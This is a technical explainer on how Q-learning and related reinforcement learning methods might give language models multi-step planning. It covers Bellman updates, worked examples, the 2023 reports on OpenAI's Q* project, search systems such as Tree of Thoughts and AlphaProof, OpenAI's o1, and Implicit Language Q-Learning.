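# Reinforcement learning and Q-learning as a possible route to multi-step planning in language models

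## Planning, next-token prediction and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning method introduced by Chris Watkins in 1989, estimates how much future reward each available action can lead to. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers now usually follow this with reinforcement learning. OpenAI did so at scale in 2022 to make its InstructGPT model follow instructions, and other developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning.

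Planning means choosing a step now for what it makes possible later. Training a model to predict the next piece of text does not directly reward such choices. Q-learning scores every choice by its later consequences, so many researchers have proposed it, or a related method, as a route to multi-step planning in language models. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, write that reinforcement learning can enable such planning "in principle", but that the memory and computation it requires are an obstacle. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found much work on methods that adjust a model's probabilities directly, but little on methods that, like Q-learning, learn values.

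### Next-token prediction

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each language model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

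Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a training text of length $T$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, it scores −0.11 at that position, and if it gave 0.1, it scores −2.30. Each term scores a single prediction made from the document's preceding text, not from the model's own earlier output, so no term measures whether text the model writes by itself ends well.

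A next-token predictor may still be able to plan. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a perfect predictor would write every text, including carefully planned ones, exactly as often as people do. Poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, so a model may need to represent the rhyme in advance to predict the line's early words well. But next-token training encourages planning only indirectly and can fail to produce it. On the star graph, a small path-finding puzzle, it fails to teach the correct first step. A predictor trained to imitate people also learns to make mistakes as often as they do. If nine in ten writers who made a promising first move then blundered, a faithful predictor that makes the same move will also blunder nine times in ten.

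### Text as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a problem in the form of a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. Text fits this form easily. *From r to Q* (2024) and several later papers define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as adding that token to the text. The language model is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives every token a reward of 0 except the special token that ends the response, which earns the whole response's score. For a mathematics problem, the score might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

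Decision processes usually include a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which reduces the value of later rewards. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training systems for language models set it to 1, so a correct answer counts the same regardless of its length. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at the end of a thousand-token answer would be worth about 0.00004 at the first token.

Text generation differs from most reinforcement learning problems in two ways. The next state is always known, because it is the current text plus the token the model picks. Anyone can also return to an earlier state by giving the model the same partial text again, whereas a robot that has dropped a cup cannot undo the drop. Conversation is a partial exception. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) points out that the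 next state is this predictable only within the model's own turn. The other speaker's reply depends on a state of mind that the text does not fully reveal.

The main difficulty is that a single reward arrives after hundreds or thousands of decisions, and the learning method has to work out which decisions contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle it.

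### What counts as planning

In this literature, "planning" can mean producing a valid multi-step plan for a new problem, such as a list of moves for stacking blocks in which every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. Researchers test this by giving a model unfamiliar problems and checking its plans with a program. They may also replace the names of objects and actions with meaningless strings, so that memories of similar problems help less. A high score is good evidence that the system can solve such problems, but it doesn't show how, because a search, a trained intuition and a partly remembered solution can all produce the same list of moves.

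A system looks ahead at run time if it represents possible later steps and compares them before committing to the current one. A chess program does this explicitly, by playing out moves on an internal board. A language model might do it in a written reasoning trace, the text it produces for itself before answering, or somewhere in the activity of its network. Test scores are only indirect evidence of look-ahead because they measure results rather than the process. Better evidence comes from the code of a search procedure, or from an experiment in which researchers alter a network's representation of a later step and check whether its current choice changes. A trace that lists alternatives is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final choice may not depend on the list.

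In stored look-ahead, training summarizes an action's later consequences in one number, called a learned value, and the system only looks up that number at run time. Similarly, a commuter who has learned over many mornings that the left turn is quicker no longer pictures the roads beyond it. To show that a system has such values, researchers look for early choices that match later rewards even when immediate appearances are misleading. They can distinguish stored from run-time look-ahead by changing the consequences. If a sign announces that a road further on is closed, a commuter who pictures the route will adapt at once, while one who relies on habit will turn left until she learns from new experience.

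Q-learning by itself gives only stored look-ahead, because a system that acts on its Q-values takes the action with the highest value without simulating what follows. Other systems combine stored values with look-ahead at run time. Hong and colleagues trained a small network on past conversations and other recorded interactions to estimate how likely a given strategy is to lead to a given future. At run time, a large language model proposes a strategy, generates some good and bad futures, receives the network's probability for each, and revises the strategy. In their illustration, an appeal to a charity's credibility has a 40% chance of reassuring the listener and a 30% chance of seeming too vague to trust. The language model compares futures at run time without building a search tree, and the network learns to estimate their probabilities during training. Hong and colleagues report that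 this method outperformed both training the language model with reinforcement learning and searching at run time on web navigation, social deduction games and persuasion. This is evidence that stored values are useful, though the language model's ability to weigh the futures also contributes to the result.

### Q-values and how Q-learning finds them

The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward that a system can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes the best possible choices from then on. These values obey the Bellman optimality equation:

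$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The term $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is any action available there. $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ averages over the possible next states. So the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the value of the best action it leads to. When a model writes text without interruption, $s'$ is certain and $\gamma$ is normally 1. The immediate reward is 0 before the final token, so the value of each earlier token then equals the value of the best token that can follow it.

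Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and moves them toward agreement with this equation. After each recorded step it applies the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

in which $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket holds the gap between a target (the reward plus the best estimate at the next state) and the old estimate. Part of the target is itself an estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The alternative is a Monte Carlo value, for which one completes many attempts from the same point and averages their final rewards. A Monte Carlo value contains no guesswork about later states, but it reflects how the attempts actually continued, good play and bad alike.

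The maximum in the update also makes Q-learning off-policy, which means it can learn about the best behavior from records of other behavior. Its estimates provably converge to $Q^*$ if the system keeps a separate table entry for every state-action pair, keeps trying all the pairs, and lowers the learning rate at a suitable pace.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model can begin its answer with token A or token B. The records contain ten answers that begin with A, each with a different second token. Nine of them earned a reward of 0 and one earned 1. Answers that begin with B always earned 0.5.

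The Monte Carlo value of A is the average of its ten results, 0.1, and that of B is 0.5. A system that picks the higher value starts with B. Q-learning reaches the opposite verdict. Let all estimates start at 0, set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 1, and let each round update every estimate once, with first tokens before second tokens. The values then develop as follows:

| Round | Winning token after A | Token A | Token B |
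|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first round, only the winning second token increases in value, because of its reward of 1. In the second round, A gains part of that value because its update uses the maximum value among the second tokens. By the third round, A has a higher value than B. The nine failures do not lower A's value, because the update uses only the maximum.

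Both sets of values are correct. A is worth 0.1 to a system that will continue as the records did, and 1 to a system that will choose the winning continuation. Much of the hope for Q-learning rests on this difference. A first step can look bad on average because most who took it failed afterwards, but a planner that can avoid their mistakes should still take it. Snell and colleagues give a language example, which they concede may seem contrived, where the goal is to produce the sentence with the most positive sentiment. Most sentences that start with "The movie was" are favorable and most that start with "The movie wasn't" are not, but the very best ones also start with "The movie wasn't". A model that relies on averages is steered away from that opening.

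The argument holds only if the model can choose the winning continuation. If one reader in ten liked an answer that the other nine disliked, the Bellman equation would average over the next states, and Q-learning would also give A a value of 0.1.

Simply copying the best recorded answer could also have solved this example, but Q-learning is meant to do more. Snell and colleagues describe an ability called stitching, in which a method joins the good part of one attempt to the good part of another and so behaves better than anything in the records. This works in a maze because two routes can cross at the same square. In text, however, the state is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to exactly the same state. Stitching therefore depends on the network treating similar texts as similar states, and the convergence proof for tables doesn't cover how well a network will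 do that.

### What the maximum costs

Estimates contain errors, and taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose that every token at some point is truly worth 0.5 and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten estimates will then exceed the true value by about 0.15 on average, and the highest of 100,000 by about 0.44. Real errors are not independent, so the second figure is only an indication, but the vocabulary size is realistic, since Yang and colleagues give a range of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. A network can output values for all of these tokens in a single pass, which takes little computation, but each recorded text shows what followed from only one token at each position. Snell and colleagues therefore limit the maximum to tokens that the source of the records might plausibly have written.

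Errors also spread, because each estimate serves as a target for the one before it. Yang and colleagues describe the "deadly triad": when a method bootstraps in this way, learns from data collected by another policy, and stores its values in a network, the values can grow without limit. Q-learning for language models does all three. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a researcher who mainly works on off-policy methods argues that bias in the targets builds up with the length of the task, and doubts that current versions can handle problems that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions. The study behind the essay, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested standard methods for learning from fixed datasets on simulated manipulation, puzzle and navigation tasks. Even with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size, many of the methods leveled off well below the best possible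 performance. Methods that passed rewards back over several steps at a time, and so bootstrapped less often, did much better.

None of those tasks involved language, and text generation has deterministic transitions, which removes one source of error. But the length of the chain is still a serious concern for a method that treats every token as a step. In the table above, it took one extra round for the reward to reach the first token from the second. In a thousand-token answer, with updates in the same order, it would take 999 extra rounds. The essay's author is still optimistic about Q-learning and treats these results as a reason to look for better algorithms. Yang and colleagues also list several value-based methods for language models that needed less data or trained more stably than the methods they were compared with, though there are few such studies.

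### Policy gradients, critics and the KL penalty

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradients, which change the model's probabilities without first learning Q-values. The model writes complete answers and receives their rewards, and training then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give the basic form:

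$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\big(R_t-b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The left side is the direction in which to move the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the model's probability for the token it wrote, $R_t$ is the reward that followed, and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline such as the average reward. In the two-token example, take a model that starts with A or B equally often and then continues as the records did. Its average reward is 0.3. Answers that begin with A average 0.2 less, so training makes A less likely, while the rare success makes the winning token after A more likely. A becomes the better opening once the model picks that winning token more than half the time, but training can favor A only if the model still sometimes starts with it by then. Policy gradients can find the same plan as Q-learning, but they need fresh attempts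 and enough exploration. Fresh attempts are relatively easy to generate with language models, which helps explain why this approach is the dominant one. PPO, a widely used version, also limits how far one round of training can shift a token's probability.

A critic is a second learned function that estimates $V(s)$, the expected reward from state $s$, before the next token is chosen. It replaces the crude average with a baseline for each point in the text. In the example, an accurate critic would give 0.3 at the start and 0.1 after A, so A would get blame for a loss of 0.2 and the winning second token would get credit for a gain of 0.9. PPO uses the critic only to judge tokens during training, not to choose them. The critic estimates the value of the model's current behavior, without taking a maximum over better alternatives. It also requires a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues note that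 it is typically as large as the language model, and Liu and colleagues add that its errors can destabilize training on long reasoning. Some methods, such as GRPO, drop the critic and compare several answers to the same prompt.

Training on reward alone can pull a model far from ordinary language, toward whatever text happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. A coefficient, $\beta$, sets its strength. The penalty also changes what a state is worth, because a system now pays for choosing continuations that the reference model finds unlikely. The best achievable value becomes

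$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Q^*$ now includes the cost of later penalties. Suppose that the reference model gives each of the ten continuations after A a probability of 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$ the state after A is worth 0.77, and with $\beta=1$ it is worth 0.16. The state after B is worth 0.5 in both cases, and the two are equal at a $\beta$ of about 0.23. A weak penalty therefore brings the value of A close to the 1 of Q-learning, and a strong one brings it close to the Monte Carlo average of 0.1.

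The penalty also ties values to probabilities. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that under it the optimal policy, $Q^*$ and $V^*$ determine one another, so that any two of them give the third:

$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}$$

The left side compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same token. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses this comparison to score partial answers token by token, without a separate value network. The equation holds exactly only for an optimal model. For any other model, the difference in probabilities at best approximates stored look-ahead, and its accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

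## OpenAI's Q* reports and systems that combine values with search

In November 2023, press reports about an unreleased OpenAI project named Q* introduced a wide audience to the idea of learned values for language models. The name matches the symbol for the optimal Q-value, $Q^*$, and many commentators guessed that OpenAI had combined Q-learning with a language model. OpenAI has not published a description of the project. Other groups have built systems like those the commentators imagined, in which a language model generates steps, a value function scores them and a search algorithm selects which to pursue.

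### The reports of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. On November 22, two anonymous sources told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), the sources called the letter one of several grievances behind the dismissal. One source said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about its future.

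The technology outlet The Information published its own report the same day. Its follow-up article, *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* (2023), gives a more restrained account, in which senior researchers had built a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. The original report credited Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with building it.

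Much of this remains unconfirmed. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. An earlier version of the same article, by Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), cited a source who said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told employees about the project and the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had only alerted staff to the coming news stories, without commenting on their accuracy. Two people familiar with the board's thinking then told The Messenger, in *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), that the board had not received a letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, published by The Decoder, noted that a source for The Verge also denied that the board had received a letter.

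The project's existence is better supported. When a journalist from The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called the reports an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q project* treats this as indirect confirmation, which seems fair, since Altman could have denied the story.

The reported mathematical ability was less remarkable than the coverage suggested, because OpenAI's GPT-4, released eight months earlier, already answered 92% of the questions in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. If the reports were accurate, the excitement inside OpenAI probably came from how the new model reached its answers or how quickly it was improving, but the public had almost no information about either.

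### The conjectures

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, initially guessed that the name Q* meant "a vague merging of Q-learning and A* search", A* being a classic search algorithm. He recognized that the name might refer only to the value function of the best policy, but thought this unlikely. Two days after the reports, *The Q\*, hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023) proposed a more detailed design. A language model would generate a tree of reasoning steps, a process reward model (a network that scores individual steps) would grade each one, and offline reinforcement learning would train the language model on the results. Lambert mentioned Snell and colleagues' Implicit Language Q-Learning as one suitable algorithm. The "vast computing resources" would be used to have AI systems, rather than people, grade the steps.

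Others based their guesses about Q\* on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* pointed out that OpenAI had already published similar work, in which one model generated solutions to math problems and another, a verifier, judged them. The newsletter's writer made the "educated guess" that Q\* added search, which AlphaGo also used, but said he had no inside sources. According to The Decoder's *Q\*, AGI and a briefly unemployed CEO*, Jim Fan of Nvidia suggested much the same design, combining tree search, step scores and a learning algorithm such as Q-learning.

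Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that Q* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning". He based this on OpenAI's recent hiring of Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. LeCun believed OpenAI had hired Brown to work on planning. Brown had announced in June 2023 that he would try to generalize the search methods used in such games. He argued that a new cancer drug would justify answers that were a thousand times slower and more expensive.

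These conjectures differ in when the planning would take place. In the AlphaGo version, the system looks ahead at run time by searching each time it receives a question. In Lambert's detailed version, the search mainly produces training data, and the finished model could then answer without searching, relying on look-ahead stored during training. None of the commentators had seen the system, and their evidence (a name, a new employee and some earlier papers) fitted both versions.

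### How such a system would work

Search is useful when a series of sensible steps can end in failure. Understanding AI gives the example of a wedding with fifteen guests and five tables of three, where some guests refuse to sit together. GPT-4 filled three tables, one after another, and then got stuck because only two tables remained and Henry, Louise and Margaret, no two of whom would share a table, still needed seats.

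The article says that no specific step was a mistake. In fact GPT-4 did break a rule at the third table, where it put Grant next to Ingrid against his wishes. But the example still works if Kimmie takes Ingrid's place. All three tables then satisfy every guest, and the remaining six people still cannot be seated. After the second table a full solution had existed:

| Table | Guests |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Chuck, Donald |
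| 2 | Bethany, Fiona, Ellen |
| 3 | Henry, Grant, Jason |
| 4 | Louise, Ingrid, Nancy |
| 5 | Margaret, Olivia, Kimmie |

Filling the third table without any of the three incompatible guests made the seating impossible to complete. A program that only checks whether each table obeys the rules would still approve that step. A value function estimates whether the seating can still be completed, so an accurate one would give the resulting position a value of 0.

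In the conjectured system, the partial seating plan is the state. The language model proposes candidates for the next table, say "Grant, Jason, Kimmie" and "Henry, Grant, Jason", and the value function scores each resulting position. The search algorithm expands the higher-scoring position by having the language model generate further proposals, and keeps the other on a list. If the value function wrongly scores the table with Kimmie higher, the search soon finds no legal arrangement of the last two tables. It then backtracks, abandoning this branch for the best position left on the list.

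Learned values and search can therefore partly replace each other. A system with perfect values could pick the best-scoring table each time and never have to go back, while one with useless values would have to try arrangements blindly. Real systems fall in between, and the better their learned values are, the less they need to search at run time.

#### A* search

A* was designed to find the cheapest route through a network, such as the shortest drive between two towns. It gives every partial route $s$ the score

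$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s)$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost so far and $h(s)$, the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost still to come. The algorithm always extends the partial route with the lowest $f$. A route that has cost 5 and probably needs 1 more, for a total of 6, takes priority over one that has cost 3 and probably needs 4 more. Backtracking needs no special rule, because an older route moves to the front of the queue as soon as the current one looks worse. If $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete route that A* selects is guaranteed to be a cheapest one.

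When the search maximizes reward instead of minimizing cost, the signs are reversed. The search expands the state with the highest $f$, and the guarantee requires that $h$ never underestimate the reward still available. The natural heuristic is then $h(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$, the best total reward obtainable from $s$ onward. This is the technical basis for the guess that Q* stood for Q-learning plus A*. However, the guarantee no longer holds when a neural network estimates $Q^*$, because its estimates can be too low.

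#### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo used another algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly plays out lines of moves from the current position, evaluates the positions they reach, and passes each evaluation back to every move along the line. In the version from AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, each simulation follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

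Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the simulations that took action $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for that action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that after 100 simulations a favored move has a probability of 0.9, 96 visits and an average of 0.50, while an unusual one has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.55. With $c=1$ their scores are 0.59 and 0.75, so the next simulation goes to the unusual move. If its results stay good, it can eventually receive more visits than the favored move.

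Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said that AlphaGo rated its most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, as unlikely but plausible, and found through search that it was very good. The $Q$ in this formula is a plain average over simulations and does not come from Q-learning.

Understanding AI described two obstacles to using such a system for general reasoning. First, many written answers require a person to judge them, whereas a Go program can learn from millions of games against itself because Go has clear winners. Second, AlphaGo's networks stayed fixed during a game, whereas a mathematician learns about a problem from a failed approach and changes what to try next.

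### Systems that researchers have built

Six months before the Q* reports, Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind showed in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) what search alone could add to a language model. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. Each solution takes three steps, and each step replaces two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient.

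At every step GPT-4 proposed possible operations. In a separate prompt, it then rated whether the remaining numbers were sure, likely or impossible to reach 24. The search program kept the five best positions and discarded the rest. On 100 fairly hard puzzles the results were as follows:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One written chain of reasoning | 4% |
| Best of 100 written chains | 49% |
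| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one position | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five positions | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains failed after their first operation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. This is a small version of the wedding problem, and it explains why even a rough judgment of each position helped so much. Yao and colleagues also tested 100 chains per puzzle, counting the puzzle as solved if any chain was correct. Even by this generous standard, the chains solved fewer puzzles than the search, though they cost somewhat less ($0.47 per puzzle against $0.74).

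For small crosswords, Tree of Thoughts used a search that could undo earlier words. It placed 60% of words correctly, compared with 16% for ordinary written reasoning and 20% for the same search without backtracking. Tree of Thoughts involved no reinforcement learning. The values were GPT-4's own verbal ratings, and the look-ahead was explicit in the search program's code.

#### A learned Q-value as the heuristic

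In June 2024, Wang, Deng and colleagues, from the company Skywork AI and Nanyang Technological University, published a paper that is also named Q*. Nothing connects it to OpenAI's project, but it is the closest published match to the guess about Q-learning and A*. Its states are a question plus the reasoning steps written so far, its actions are whole steps instead of tokens, and its score is

$$f(s)=g(s)+\lambda\max_{a}Q(s,a)$$

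The term $g(s)$ combines the rewards for the steps already taken, $\lambda$ sets the weight of future rewards, and the maximum covers only the few next steps to which the language model assigns the highest probability. Snell and colleagues' method limits the maximum in a similar way.

Wang and colleagues describe several ways to train the Q-value. One repeatedly applies the Q-learning target to recorded solutions. Another samples many continuations from a step and takes the best result instead of the average. The language model stays unchanged at run time, and the search alone determines which steps to extend. With this method, 7-billion-parameter models reached 80.8% on GSM8K, 55.4% on the harder MATH benchmark and 77.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. These scores were higher than those from choosing the best of several complete solutions. The gains show that learned Q-values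 can guide a search over text, but they are weaker evidence about long plans, since grade-school problems need only a few steps.

#### Search inside and outside the model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned to games in which a move can matter many turns later. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on text records of chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. The model learned to track the board, list legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. For chess, the training values came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, so the model learned from the results of another program's search rather than learning values through Q-learning.

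In external search, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search, using the model to propose moves, predict the resulting positions and estimate their values. It did not use a game engine at run time. For internal search, the researchers trained the model to write out a search tree of moves, replies and values as text, and then choose a move. Both methods played better than the model did without search. The external version reached grandmaster level in chess while examining about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster does.

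Internal search shows that a model can generate and compare possible futures within its own output, without a separate search program. This helps in interpreting later models, but it is weaker evidence about models that learned to reason in some other way, because the researchers deliberately trained this one on written search trees.

#### Successors in mathematics

Later systems dealt with the problem of judging answers by working in fields where a computer can check them. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had a small model write each step of a solution in both words and Python code, and kept only the steps whose code ran. Monte Carlo tree search then gave each step a Q-value based on how often attempts that included it reached the correct answer. The researchers used these values to train a second model to prefer good steps to bad ones, and repeated the cycle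 four times, using each round's models to produce the next round's data. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. Better training and search at run time both contributed, so the gain does not measure the benefit of search alone.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closer to AlphaGo's design. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its network suggests the next step and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search based on AlphaZero's uses both. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. For difficult problems, it generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original. This training takes a lot of compute, but it directly answers the objection that a fixed network cannot learn from the problem it is trying to solve.

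The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search without success while developing its R1 model, and abandoned it. Searching over ordinary prose is harder than searching for proofs in the formal language Lean, where the valid moves are limited and software can reliably check the result.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of its o1 model, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, attributed this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on the trace. It said o1 had learned to correct mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a new approach when the current one failed. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at run time. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of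 the problems with one answer per problem, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention Q-learning or describe a tree search. It did mention one learned scorer, which it used to rank 1,000 generated answers to each AIME problem, raising the result to 93%. The scorer judged finished answers from outside the model, so this result is evidence that learned scores were useful to OpenAI, but not that o1 used them to choose its steps. OpenAI also did not name its reinforcement learning algorithm. It may have trained o1 with a critic, which would be a kind of value function, but it is not clear from the published record whether it did.

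In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably weaker than top players without that time. Its tree search suited Go but did not work in poker, whereas o1's way of using extra time was general. The team had long discussed how to make a language model backtrack. When they tried letting it think for longer, at first only as a baseline, backtracking and self-correction appeared "almost emergently". Lightman had not expected this from a model that predicts one token after another. He also said that the new method had beaten the specialized systems the team had previously built for mathematics.

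This account fits better with a model that backtracks within its own trace than with one directed by an outside search program. However, it comes from the developers, who were open about the limits on what they could share. OpenAI hid the full traces from users, partly for competitive reasons, which made it harder for outsiders to check how the model explored alternatives. Lambert returned to the subject in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, which describes o1 as "doing an online search for the user". That is a reasonable description of a trace that tries one approach after another, but it is an interpretation, not a disclosed algorithm. When OpenAI (2025) introduced the later o3 and o4-mini models, it again described the series simply as "trained to think for longer before responding".

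The link between o1 and Q* is partly an inference. The interview identifies o1 with an internal project named Strawberry, and Reuters had reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Strawberry was formerly known as Q*. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the first results that made him confident about training reasoning models came in mid-2023, in a project named "RLSlow", and that he spent that night at the office with "Szymon". The date fits the reports about Q*, and so do the people, if "Szymon" is Szymon Sidor. However, the passage does not mention Q*, and RLSlow could have been the same project, a part of it, or a separate but related one.

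If Q* did lead to o1, LeCun was broadly right that OpenAI was working on planning, and the guess about reinforcement learning on reasoning steps was also close. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed about o1 supports the more specific guesses of A* and an AlphaGo-style search at run time. Those guesses may still have been right about the 2023 prototype, since the team tried several approaches before o1 and OpenAI has not said what the Q stood for.

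## Implicit Language Q-Learning: Q-values for each token

In 2022, Snell and colleagues published Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), the algorithm Lambert mentioned in his guess about Q*. ILQL learns a Q-value for every possible next token from a fixed collection of texts with rewards, and uses these values to steer a language model. All the experiments used GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, far fewer than current systems.

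### Learning the values

ILQL combines two networks. Snell and colleagues fine-tune one of them on the recorded text in the ordinary way, so that it imitates whoever produced the records. This is the behavior model, $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The other, the value network, is a second copy of GPT-2 with small extra networks, called heads, attached to its output. A Q head estimates the value of each token in the vocabulary as the next action, and a V head estimates the value of the text so far. The Q head learns by minimizing

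$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

This resembles the Q-learning update, except that $V(s')$ takes the place of the maximum over next tokens. To keep unrecorded tokens out of the maximum, the V head learns only from recorded ones, through an asymmetric loss known as expectile regression:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[w_\tau\big(\hat Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right],\qquad w_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if }\hat Q(s,a)\ge V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

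With $\tau=0.5$, the loss weights errors in both directions equally, so $V$ is the average of the recorded tokens' values. With $\tau=0.9$, the loss weights an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ moves toward the upper end of those values. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches their maximum.

The earlier example with two tokens, in which only one of A's ten continuations earned a reward of 1 and B always earned 0.5, shows how strong this effect is. If the Q-values of the continuations are exact, the value of A is $\tau/(9-8\tau)$:

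| $\tau$ | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A becomes the better choice only when $\tau$ exceeds 0.9. Snell and colleagues used values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in most of their experiments, so ILQL in practice lies between the average of the records and the best of them, and it can still pass over a winning continuation that is rare enough.

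The Q head has no such asymmetry, so in conversation it averages over the other speakers' replies. Only the choice among the model's own tokens is weighted toward the best ones.

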